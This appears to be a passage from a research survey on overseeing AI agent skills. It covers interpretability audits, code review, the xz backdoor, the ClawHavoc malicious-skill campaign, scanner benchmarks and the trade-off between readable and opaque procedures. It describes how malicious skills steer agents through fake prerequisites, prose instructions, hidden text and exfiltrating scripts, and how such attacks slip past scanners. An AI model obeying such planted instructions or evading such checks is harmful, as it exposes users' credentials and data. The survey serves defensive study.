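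The researchers then asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits like this would change a behavior. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three improved its predictions. On Gemma, the tools changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

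Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do well on planted behavior because it stands out. When a model hides a secret word, the word appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the conversation, so nothing seems out of place. The tools often showed both the cause and the behavior, but when an edit did change a behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

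Success on planted behavior therefore shows that a tool can work, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the tool would find behavior that nobody planted. This limitation may matter less for stored skills than for whole commercial models. A skill trained into an agent's weights is often a narrow addition to a known model, so an auditor may have the original for comparison, which resembles the conditions under which white-box tools have done best. Even then, theory shows that a skilled attacker can make the change undetectable under some training methods.

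### How much auditors still depend on behavior

The case that interpretability is improving fast rests on about a year of results. In 2025, AI investigators needed a tool trained on the planted documents to find the hidden objective from internals. By May 2026 they could find it without training a tool on those documents, and the same kind of tool had helped trace a fault in a leading commercial model to its training data. Further progress doesn't require a theory of what each weight does, because the newest tools are themselves language models and may improve as language models do. Shenoy and colleagues found some support for this in one family of models, where introspection adapters correctly described 37.7% of held-out behaviors at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion.

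One objection is that researchers could have learned much of what these tools find from behavior alone. Karvonen and colleagues revisited four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed researchers to a cause, including the switch to Russian and the rigged calculator. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every case, both models had the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Researchers would still have to identify the right guess, but the white-box tools didn't help with that when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on natural behaviors.

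Bazzani and Mossing's results support the same conclusion. Descriptions of a small model's activations were a better guide to an essay writer's native language than the small model's answers to direct questions. Opus 4.8 did much better still by reading the essay. In the audits of clinical bias, black-box success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words.

*Pando* (2026) compares black-box and white-box methods on models built to explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. Both kinds of method worked from the same set of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as any white-box method. When they were misleading or absent, some white-box methods had an advantage. This supports using white-box tools for the cases that worry overseers most, but an auditor seldom knows in advance whether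 a model's explanations are truthful. Auditors can use both approaches separately and investigate wherever the results differ.

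## Records from code projects and skill registries

Records of everyday review can show which problems reviewers raise, what happens after someone raises one, and how faults that everyone missed were later found. They can't give a detection rate, because nobody has a full list of the faults.

### What reviewers raise and what happens next

*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) studied 135,560 review comments from the open-source projects OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, and PHP, a programming language for websites. Software picked out comments that might concern security, and the researchers classified 6,146 of them by hand.

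Reviewers had raised 35 of the 40 categories of security weakness that the researchers looked for. In a preliminary sample of 400 comments from each project, reviewers mentioned general weaknesses, such as a missing check on input, at least 21 times as often as explicit vulnerabilities. That may be an advantage, since a reviewer can point out a missing check without first working out how someone could exploit it.

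Errors in handling memory and other resources made up 17% to 29% of the projects' publicly reported vulnerabilities, but only 4% to 9% of the weaknesses reviewers raised. Reviewers may be bad at spotting such errors, but some gap is to be expected because a fault they catch never becomes a reported vulnerability.

Raising a concern often didn't lead to a fix. Developers tried to fix the problem in 39% to 41% of cases. In another 30% to 36%, they acknowledged it but changed nothing at the time, because they either planned a separate fix or couldn't agree on one. Discussion cleared up 14% to 26% of the concerns. In 6% to 9% of cases, the project accepted the change with the discussion still unresolved. An experiment that counts only the faults reviewers find will therefore overstate how many faults review prevents.

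Developers' own accounts suggest that many don't look for security problems unless someone reminds them. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 people who review code. When asked what they look for, only 9 of the 182 mentioned security, but when later asked about security, 111 said they always consider it. The unprompted answer is probably closer to their habits, given how much an instruction to look for security problems raised detection in the controlled experiments. Most respondents said their employers or projects expected them to keep code secure, but two thirds said they received no security training. Some also mentioned code from outside libraries, which reviewers usually don't see because it isn't part of the change under review.

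### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known recent failure of review involved such a library, xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, mostly alone and without pay. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, which may have been fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the power to approve changes and publish releases.

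In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads part of xz, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine. Most of the malicious code was inside test files that looked like damaged compressed data, which nobody can read as text. The instructions that unpacked it were in the downloadable release but not in the project's public repository, so a person who read every change in the repository wouldn't have seen them. Jia Tan also disabled a separate security feature by adding a stray period to a configuration file, and that change was visible in the repository.

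Ordinary tests couldn't trigger the backdoor without the secret key. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, discovered it from its side effects. Logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he remembered odd memory errors from earlier tests. He traced both to xz and published his findings on March 29, 2024. The backdoored version had reached development and test releases of several Linux systems, but not the stable releases that most servers use.

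Readable code helped once Freund suspected xz, because he could work out much of what the build script did by reading it. Review had failed earlier mainly because the attacker could approve changes and the release differed from the code that others could inspect. A more careful attacker might have avoided the half-second delay, and a case that somebody happened to notice doesn't show how many similar ones remain hidden.

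### More material for each reviewer

AI has greatly increased the amount of code that people need to review. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,000 changes that five AI coding agents proposed to 61,000 public projects. One developer submitted as many changes in three days with an agent as in the previous three years. The agents' changes were simpler than people's, and projects accepted them less often.

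Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes than those on other teams. It also linked AI use to changes that were 154% larger on average and reviews that took 91% longer. If the first two figures applied to the same team, its reviewers would face about five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54 ≈ 5.0) and, working the same hours, could spend about a fifth as much time on each line. The longer review times are compatible with this because they include time spent waiting for a reviewer. These are correlations, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

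Skill registries, the public sites where people share skills, have grown even faster. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, found 3,984 skills in the whole history of ClawHub up to early February 2026. Later that year, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected 85,130 from the same registry. They report that another registry, SkillsMP, lists more than four million skill files, though many may be copies. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 330 years to read four million files at ten minutes each.

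Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that manual review isn't feasible at this scale. They work for Snyk, which sells security scanners, but the numbers support their conclusion if the aim is to read every skill, though a company that uses only twenty can still read all of those.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign, now called ClawHavoc, that had spread malicious skills through ClawHub. ClawHub is the skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. Jiang and colleagues put the total at nearly 1,200 skills, which stole cryptocurrency wallets, browser passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services.

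*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from the ClawHub registry and its mirrors. Of these, 86.3% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an ordinary-looking task. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills. A typical skill listed a helper program as a requirement and linked to a download. Anyone who opened the file could read that instruction, but it looked like ordinary setup. The harmful program was on another site, so even a careful reader of the whole folder couldn't have examined it.

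Finding such skills didn't always get them removed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious, and eight of them were still available on ClawHub when the team published its report.

### What the surveys of skills counted

Surveys give very different figures for how many skills are dangerous, mainly because they count different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two registries in December 2025. They dropped duplicates, near-empty files and skills that were no longer available, which left 31,132. Their software searched these for 14 suspicious patterns and found at least one in 26.1%.

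The survey's term for these patterns, "vulnerabilities", covers deliberate attacks, careless code and practices that are only risky, such as asking for more access than the skill needs. Only 5.2% of the skills had a pattern serious enough to suggest malicious intent, so the 26.1% figure greatly overstates how common attacks are. On hand-labelled examples, 86.7% of the software's detections were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real cases. These errors nearly cancel out, because correcting for both gives 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or about 27%, so the original figure is a reasonable estimate of how common risky patterns are.

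The odds of having a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for skills with only instructions. Scripts can do more damage, but they also give scanning software more to recognize, so this difference doesn't show that prose is safer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted only skills with confirmed malicious behavior. They started with 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

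1. Software searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these on an isolated computer that contained fake passwords and keys. Of the 4,287, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers examined those 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

The true number is probably higher. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and when the researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates, most had triggers that the run hadn't set off. Of those 413, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed, which suggests about 80 missed attacks among all the rejected candidates. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern in the first step.

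However, some of the 157 may not have been malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed them again with a stricter focus on whether the author meant to harm the user. They confirmed 95 as malicious and judged 34 harmless. The other 28 were either risky without being malicious or too unclear to classify. The registries had already removed all 157.

For *Malicious Or Not* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 6.0% of skills on SkillsDirectory, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 46.8% on ClawHub. Much of this variation comes from differences between the scanners. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh.

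Different scanners also flagged different skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and at least one of them flagged 8,402. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when viewed with the rest of their project. For example, a command that deletes files makes sense in a project for cleaning up disks. Of 2,887 flagged skills, about 15 (0.52%) were in projects that still looked malicious. That suggests most of the warnings were false alarms, but it isn't strong evidence that the other skills were safe. A language model judged each project from extracts, with at most 100 lines from each of three code files, so it could easily have missed an attack elsewhere.

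*From Instructions to Exploits*, a later survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), found a higher share of malicious skills on ClawHub than Liu, Chen and colleagues had found elsewhere. It used a scanner, test runs and manual checks to confirm 627 malicious skills among 66,157.

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Skills with any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% of 31,132 |
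| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills flagged by a marketplace's own scanners | 6.0% to 46.8%, by marketplace |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 1.9% of 3,984 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious skills confirmed by tests and manual checks | 0.95% of 66,157 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Malicious behavior seen in a test and confirmed by two people | 0.16% of 98,380 |

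Even the last three rows don't show whether attacks became more or less common, because their sites, dates and methods differ.

A skill can also change after someone has reviewed it. Some marketplaces only link to projects on GitHub, and if a project's owner changes their username, somebody else may be able to claim the old name. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that an attacker could have replaced this way.

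### Testing scanners on known attacks

Registries depend on scanners to find attacks. Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 skills they treated as harmless because these were the most popular on ClawHub and had passed its checks. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, which the researchers included only after running them to confirm the attack. Another 703 came from real registries, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners.

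| Scanner | Detection rate, all attacks | False alarm rate | Detection rate, 703 real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |

VirusTotal and Snyk's scanner raised few false alarms but missed more than 70% of the attacks in the full test. They did much better on the real attacks because most of those used the same trick, a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, found 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole passwords and keys. Its detection rate could fall sharply if attackers changed their methods. A scanner from Sentry had the highest detection rate in the full test, 98.4%, but also flagged 23.4% of the harmless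 skills.

### Why attacks written in prose are hard to classify

Of the problems that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, the main instruction file, and only 8.5% were in separate scripts. An instruction file can also include commands for the agent to run, so the problems in SKILL.md weren't necessarily all written in prose.

Several scanners did worse when the attack was entirely in prose. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. It found only 35.8% of the instructions that made the agent give biased or false answers. Cisco's scanner without a language model found 46.9% of the attacks in code and 18.7% of those in instructions.

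Guo and colleagues explain that harmful code often leaves specific evidence, such as a connection to an unknown server, but a harmful sentence may leave none. Ordinary skills also contain instructions about the agent's role, responses and goals, so a scanner has to judge whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. "Recommend our partner's products first" could be the purpose of a shop's sales skill, but would be an attack in a skill advertised as giving neutral reviews.

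That purpose may not be enough either. To judge "Treat requests from account 80417 as already approved", a scanner would need the shop's refund policy. The Python version of the exception might pass too, since `customer_id == 80417` doesn't steal passwords or contact a server. These tests mostly measure how well scanners find recognizable attacks, so they provide little evidence about exceptions that only the owner of a business would recognize as wrong.

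Prose attacks were also less reliable. When the researchers ran the artificial skills, they confirmed 94.5% of the code attacks and 75.8% of the prose attacks. The prose figure is generous, because they counted an attack as confirmed even if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused it. Some of the prose attacks in the benchmark may therefore be less dangerous than the code attacks.

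Attackers can also split an attack between prose and code. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions tell the agent to finish by running a backup script, which sends a file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read both to see that the skill sends the user's presentation to a stranger. To detect such cases, their scanner translates each instruction into a simple program statement, then traces how data moves between the instructions and the scripts. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, it found 95.2% of the malicious ones on average, but also flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones.

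Some text in a file doesn't appear on the screen, although the agent still receives it. Even a careful reader can't find this text by reading the file in the normal way. Simple software can reveal it, so reviewers should always use a tool to check for this kind of hiding.

### Registry scanners in November 2026

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including all four open-source ones that registries use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides an AI coding agent through a review. With the language model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. No registry was using it, and the best scanner that a registry did use missed 4.9% of the malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of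 the malicious ones. ClawHub also uses other scanners, one of which advised against installing 45.8% of the skills on the site.

Even skill-vetter may perform worse on unfamiliar attacks. With the same model, it missed about 109 of the 154 malicious skills (71%) in a separate collection.

Scanners that used a language model often identified the malicious part of a skill but let the skill through. Depending on the scanner, this accounted for 64% to 90% of the misses. In many cases, skill-vetter dismissed a malicious instruction because the folder contained no code to carry it out, although the agent could have followed the instruction without code. AI-Infra-Guard identified instructions to bias company valuations but treated them as a compliance matter. Similarly, in OpenSSL and PHP, people raised concerns and then accepted the change anyway.

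Scan results could also vary between runs. Yang and colleagues took the disputed set of 157 skills, left out the 28 that were unclear or risky, and scanned the rest three times. AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of them and skill-vetter on 33.3%, so one clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Some of these problems are easy to reduce. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the mistakes they had seen. In one test with GPT-5.4, false alarms on 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9, and the scanner also missed fewer attacks. The new instructions improved the overall score in eight of nine tests. In the ninth, Qwen3.6 missed slightly more of the 154 unfamiliar attacks than before.

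### When most warnings are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Applied to a collection like the one Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, with 157 malicious skills among 98,380, it would flag:

- 157 × 0.90 ≈ 141 malicious skills
- 98,223 × 0.05 ≈ 4,911 harmless skills

Only 141 (2.8%) of the roughly 5,050 flagged skills would be malicious. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person about 21 forty-hour weeks. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%, or one flagged skill in every 700 harmless ones.

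The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the same scanner and the share of malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found on ClawHub, about 15% of the warnings would be correct. A more conservative scanner would also raise the share of correct warnings. If VirusTotal performed as it did in the full test by Guo and colleagues, it would flag only about 132 of the 98,380 skills, and about a quarter of those would be malicious, but it would miss 123 of the 157 attacks.

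To catch nearly all attacks, a registry has to accept many false alarms. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to screen instruction files and set it to catch 99% of attacks. It flagged 20% to 25% of harmless skills from familiar sources and about half of those from unfamiliar ones. In one unfamiliar collection, harmless and malicious skills differed only in a command, which might report free disk space in a harmless skill and delete files in a malicious one. The model flagged all of them, so a person would still have had to read every command.

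Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills, using a strict threshold to reduce false alarms. Human reviewers checked 359 of the flagged skills. They confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious and classed another 80 as offensive tools, such as software for attacking other systems. Reviewing 359 skills is manageable, but a strict threshold also misses more attacks.

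In the example with 5,050 flagged skills, a reviewer would see about 35 harmless skills for every malicious one, so her accuracy alone wouldn't show whether she was catching any attacks. A registry could check whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding a few known malicious skills to the queue.

### What scanner results say about human readers

Scanner results don't measure how well people find attacks. If a scanner finds 75% of prose attacks, a person might find more or fewer.

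The only human judgements in these studies come from the researchers who labelled the skills, and they worked under unusually good conditions. The two reviewers in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study agreed on 94.5% of their verdicts, but they were security researchers who could see what each skill had done when it ran. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, as the later dispute over the 157 skills shows. None of these studies measured how many attacks ordinary reviewers find in a mixture of malicious and harmless skills when they have no scanner reports or records of test runs.

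## What agents gain or lose when the form is restricted

A rule about the form of skills does little harm if agents work as well under it as before. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of what written skills contribute. It gave agents professional tasks with and without skills that people had checked. A program tested the output, and a run passed only if every test succeeded. Across seven combinations of model and agent software, the skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, to 40.6%. When agents had to write down their own procedures first, the pass rate fell by 1.3 points on average.

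A later version of the benchmark has 87 tasks and 18 combinations. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The two versions aren't directly comparable because the benchmark's tasks have changed over time, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes. One task was to identify rivers at risk of flooding. Agents without the skill improvised their statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which named the standard method and explained how to run it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

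Skills that agents wrote for themselves did worse in the new version, where they lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. In 10 of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with two of the agent programs, the agent never opened the skill. In the clearest success, the skill listed the exact items that the tests would check, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

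Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found that model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones. They put the skill in the prompt, so the model couldn't fail to open it, and the model had to answer in one step without tools. Skills added only 2.8 points on average in that test, even counting the better of the model-written and handcrafted versions. The two benchmarks together don't justify a general ban on skills that agents write.

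The 16.6-point gain in the later version of SkillsBench is probably larger than the gain agents get in ordinary use. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which somebody had already picked the right skill. In the runs collected for *SkillCore* (2026), agents loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of cases.

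In SkillsBench, short and medium-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the longest added 0.7. Only five tasks had skills that long, and the tasks differed in other ways, but a limit on length might help reviewers without hurting agents much. A rule that allowed only code would exclude much of what people now share, since 59.9% of the 767,430 public skills that Li and colleagues downloaded consist of a single instruction file. A rule that allowed only prose would exclude ready-to-run scripts, which were among the features that helped most in the ten tasks with the largest gains.

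### Prose and code on the same tasks

SkillsBench doesn't separate the effect of prose from that of scripts. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by holding the tasks and the model fixed. Its agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, for 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and saved skills for later tasks as they worked.

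| Form of the saved skills | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 5.6 |
| Prose | 36.3% | 5.9 |
| Code | 40.4% | 5.0 |

The code agent outscored the prose agent by 4.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 11.3%. But the code agent also tested its skills, while the prose agent saved its notes untested. After solving a task, the code agent wrote a function such as `search_product` and repeated the task using it. It kept the function only if the function had changed something on the website and a language model judged that the task had still succeeded.

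A further experiment on the shopping site separated form from testing:

| What the agent saved | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Untested prose | 32.6% |
| Tested code, to read but not run | 36.4% |
| Tested code rewritten as prose | 39.0% |
| Tested code that the agent could run | 40.1% |

Most of the gain came from testing. Tested prose did 6.4 points better than untested prose, and runnable code added only another 1.1 points, or about two tasks if the five sites had similar numbers of tasks. In the paper's main results, the prose agent scores 34.8% on this site, which would reduce the gain from testing to 4.2 points, still well above the gain from using code. A company that wanted prose for its reviewers could therefore keep most of the benefit by having agents test a procedure as code and then translate it into prose, though somebody would have to check that the translation left nothing out.

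The advantage of code was larger on long tasks. The prose agent took 27 steps to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, while the code agent took 4. The code agent also completed 20.7 percentage points more of the required stages over a small set of such tasks. But code was more brittle. A product-sorting function learned on the copied shop didn't work on the real Target site, where the sorting options open in a sidebar instead of a drop-down menu. The agent usually noticed such mismatches and avoided the function.

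### Moving skills into weights

A written skill takes up part of the model's input each time the agent uses it. Several methods from 2026 avoid this by training the skill into the model.

*SKILL0* gradually withdraws the written skills during training. At regular intervals, software compares the model's success with and without each skill file. It drops files that no longer help and keeps the most useful of the rest, up to a limit. The limit falls in equal steps, for example from six files to three to none. The researchers compared the result with SkillRL, which also trains the model but leaves the skills in its prompt.

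| Model size and method | Simulated household chores | Answering questions by searching | Tokens per step on chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, skills in prompt | 82.4% | 38.9% | 2,210 |
| 3 billion parameters, skills in weights | 87.9% | 40.8% | 380 |
| 7 billion parameters, skills in prompt | 89.9% | 47.1% | not reported |
| 7 billion parameters, skills in weights | 89.8% | 44.4% | 410 |

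The smaller model seems to gain from having its skills in the weights. However, the researchers compared it with a version of SkillRL, which puts skills in the prompt, that lacked two of its usual components, and this may have lowered SkillRL's scores. With the larger model, the two methods were level on chores, and SkillRL was 2.7 points ahead on questions.

SKILL0 also saves tokens in a way unrelated to skills, by turning the text of the agent's history into a compressed image. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without any skills used 1,020 tokens per step with ordinary text and 380 with images. On that basis, removing the skills accounts for about 1,190 of the 1,830 tokens saved, and the images account for the other 640. Using fewer tokens usually makes an agent cheaper and faster, although Li and colleagues found that written skills added little to the time agents took on SkillsBench.

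Continuous vectors are another way to save tokens. Tao and colleagues trained 32 vectors that beat the best of the written skills by 4.5 points on one question-answering test and 12.5 points on a mathematics test. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) replaces the text of one skill file with a LoRA module, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model. An auditor can't read the module as prose, but can compare how the model behaves with and without it. That comparison is harder when training has spread many skills through all the weights.

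Training a skill into the weights can also make an agent's written reasoning misleading. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model writes example answers with the skill in its context and then trains on those answers with the skill removed. Some of the answers contain phrases such as "According to the task guidance", so the model learns to cite guidance that is no longer in its context. A reviewer might then look for a document that the agent doesn't have. The paper proposes a training method to prevent such citations.

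Developers can also train a model while keeping its skills in prose. Chen and colleagues did this and reached 99.3% on the same set of household chores, the best result among the methods they compared. The result can't be compared directly with SKILL0's because the training differed, but it is evidence that readable skills don't have to limit accuracy. However, the training also changes the model that interprets those skills.

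### Turning a network into a small program

For some narrow tasks, developers can replace a trained network with a program or decision tree that imitates it, a process called distillation. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 such policies for tasks including simple physics problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The network serves as the expert, and the main method works as follows:

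1. The expert performs the task while software records each situation and the expert's action.
2. Software fits a simple policy, such as a decision tree, to these records.
3. The tree performs the task and reaches new situations, often because of its own mistakes.
4. Software runs the expert on those situations and adds its actions to the records.
5. Software fits a new tree to all the records, and the process repeats from step 3.

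The third and fourth steps matter because a good driver seldom comes close to a wall, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering away from one. Policies that learned only from the expert's own runs generally did worse. One variant also gives more weight to situations where a bad choice can greatly lower the score. If the expert's expected score is 10, a situation where the worst action would lead to 9 gets a weight of 1, and one where it would lead to −90 gets a weight of 100.

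Distilling a network into a tree could remove a hidden exception or conceal it. Suppose a refund network always pays customer 80417, but the records used for distillation never include that customer. The tree will then almost certainly lack the exception. That protects the shop if it runs the tree and discards the network, but not if it keeps running the network and shows reviewers only the tree.

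### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people would have been too expensive for 40,000 policies, so Kohler and colleagues used two substitutes for simulatability. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python that carries out one operation after another. One policy drives an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With its variables renamed, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

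```python
push_left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast      = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.63
push_right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At velocity −0.02 they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases, it pushes in the direction it is already moving.

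Kohler and colleagues then used the time a computer took to choose one action to estimate the work of following a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the work of reading all of it. A large tree can do poorly on size but well on time, because each decision follows only one path through it. Trees chose faster than networks, but some networks took up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

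These measures broadly matched the results of earlier experiments on people. Like complexity scores, though, they are a poor guide to hidden faults, because the exception for customer 80417 makes the refund function only 24 bytes longer.

More readable policies didn't always perform worse. In a spacecraft-landing task, the policy could be simplified up to a point without losing performance, and a small network offered the best balance between readability and performance. In Pong, a tree offered the best balance, and the most complex policies failed to solve the game. No kind of policy was best in every task, so allowing only trees would greatly reduce performance in some tasks without affecting it in others.

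In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues distilled a short program from a network that drove a simulated racing car. The program's laps took 13% longer than the network's on one track and 45% longer on another, but the program steered more smoothly. It also finished all four tracks that neither policy had trained on, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues could also prove limits on the program's steering and acceleration. They had to specify the program's general shape in advance, and without that their search found no program that could complete a lap.

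Small programs can also be useful in industry. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) trained short programs to assign factory jobs to machines. The programs outperformed both standard rules and neural networks, even with only 100 practice runs. Each program chooses among five established scheduling rules, using five summary figures such as the share of machines that are free.

### From control problems to general agents

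These control problems have short lists of inputs and possible actions, and software can run them thousands of times and score the results. A general agent reads thousands of words and can write almost anything in reply. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of values describing a situation best predicted how complex a good policy had to be. Pong needs 20 values. Another Atari game, Seaquest, needs 180, and none of their small policies could solve it. The finding that a policy can be readable without performing worse therefore doesn't carry over to a whole language-model agent.

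Restricting the form to code may still work for particular decisions within a customer-service conversation. For example, a short program can apply a refund rule that depends on only a few facts, while a language model handles the conversation. Wang and colleagues' web agents similarly planned with a model and acted through tested functions. The model would still have to work out from a customer's message whether the item was returned, and a reviewer of the program wouldn't see an error in that step.

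Researchers still don't know how much a general agent loses on its other tasks when the form is restricted. An experimenter could measure this by rewriting each checked skill from SkillsBench as prose only and as code only, separately training it into the weights, and running the same model on the same tasks with each version.

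## Whether oversight should restrict the forms agents may use

Requiring a readable form can leave an agent's performance unchanged or ruin it, depending on the task, so a rule about form needs a good reason. Some researchers would require interpretable models for serious decisions, and others want developers to keep agents' reasoning in ordinary language. Another approach is to allow any form but limit what the agent can do. Sceptics doubt that an overseer can learn much from a procedure's form.

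### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for restricting form, writing about models that influence bail, parole and medical care. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to somebody or respects what experts know about the subject. Examples include a short list of rules and a score that can only rise as a particular input rises.

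Many organizations instead keep a black box and add a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. An explanation can also match the black box's outputs but misrepresent how it produces them. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, an explanation may make it look as if it uses race, because race is correlated with both.

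In the refund example, a second model could generate the explanation "pays under $50, otherwise asks a manager" for the doctored network. That explanation would be wrong only for customer 80417.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, at least for structured data whose inputs have a clear meaning. Greater accuracy is the usual defense of black boxes, but on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data.

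Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict rearrest. It was about as accurate as three rules based on age and past crimes, but it needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 2% on a form with two.

Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally good interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) more bluntly rejects black boxes for such decisions "unless absolutely necessary". The milder version seems a better fit for agents because the duty to report would force a company to look for an interpretable model.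 Without that duty, a company that never looked could honestly say it knew of none.

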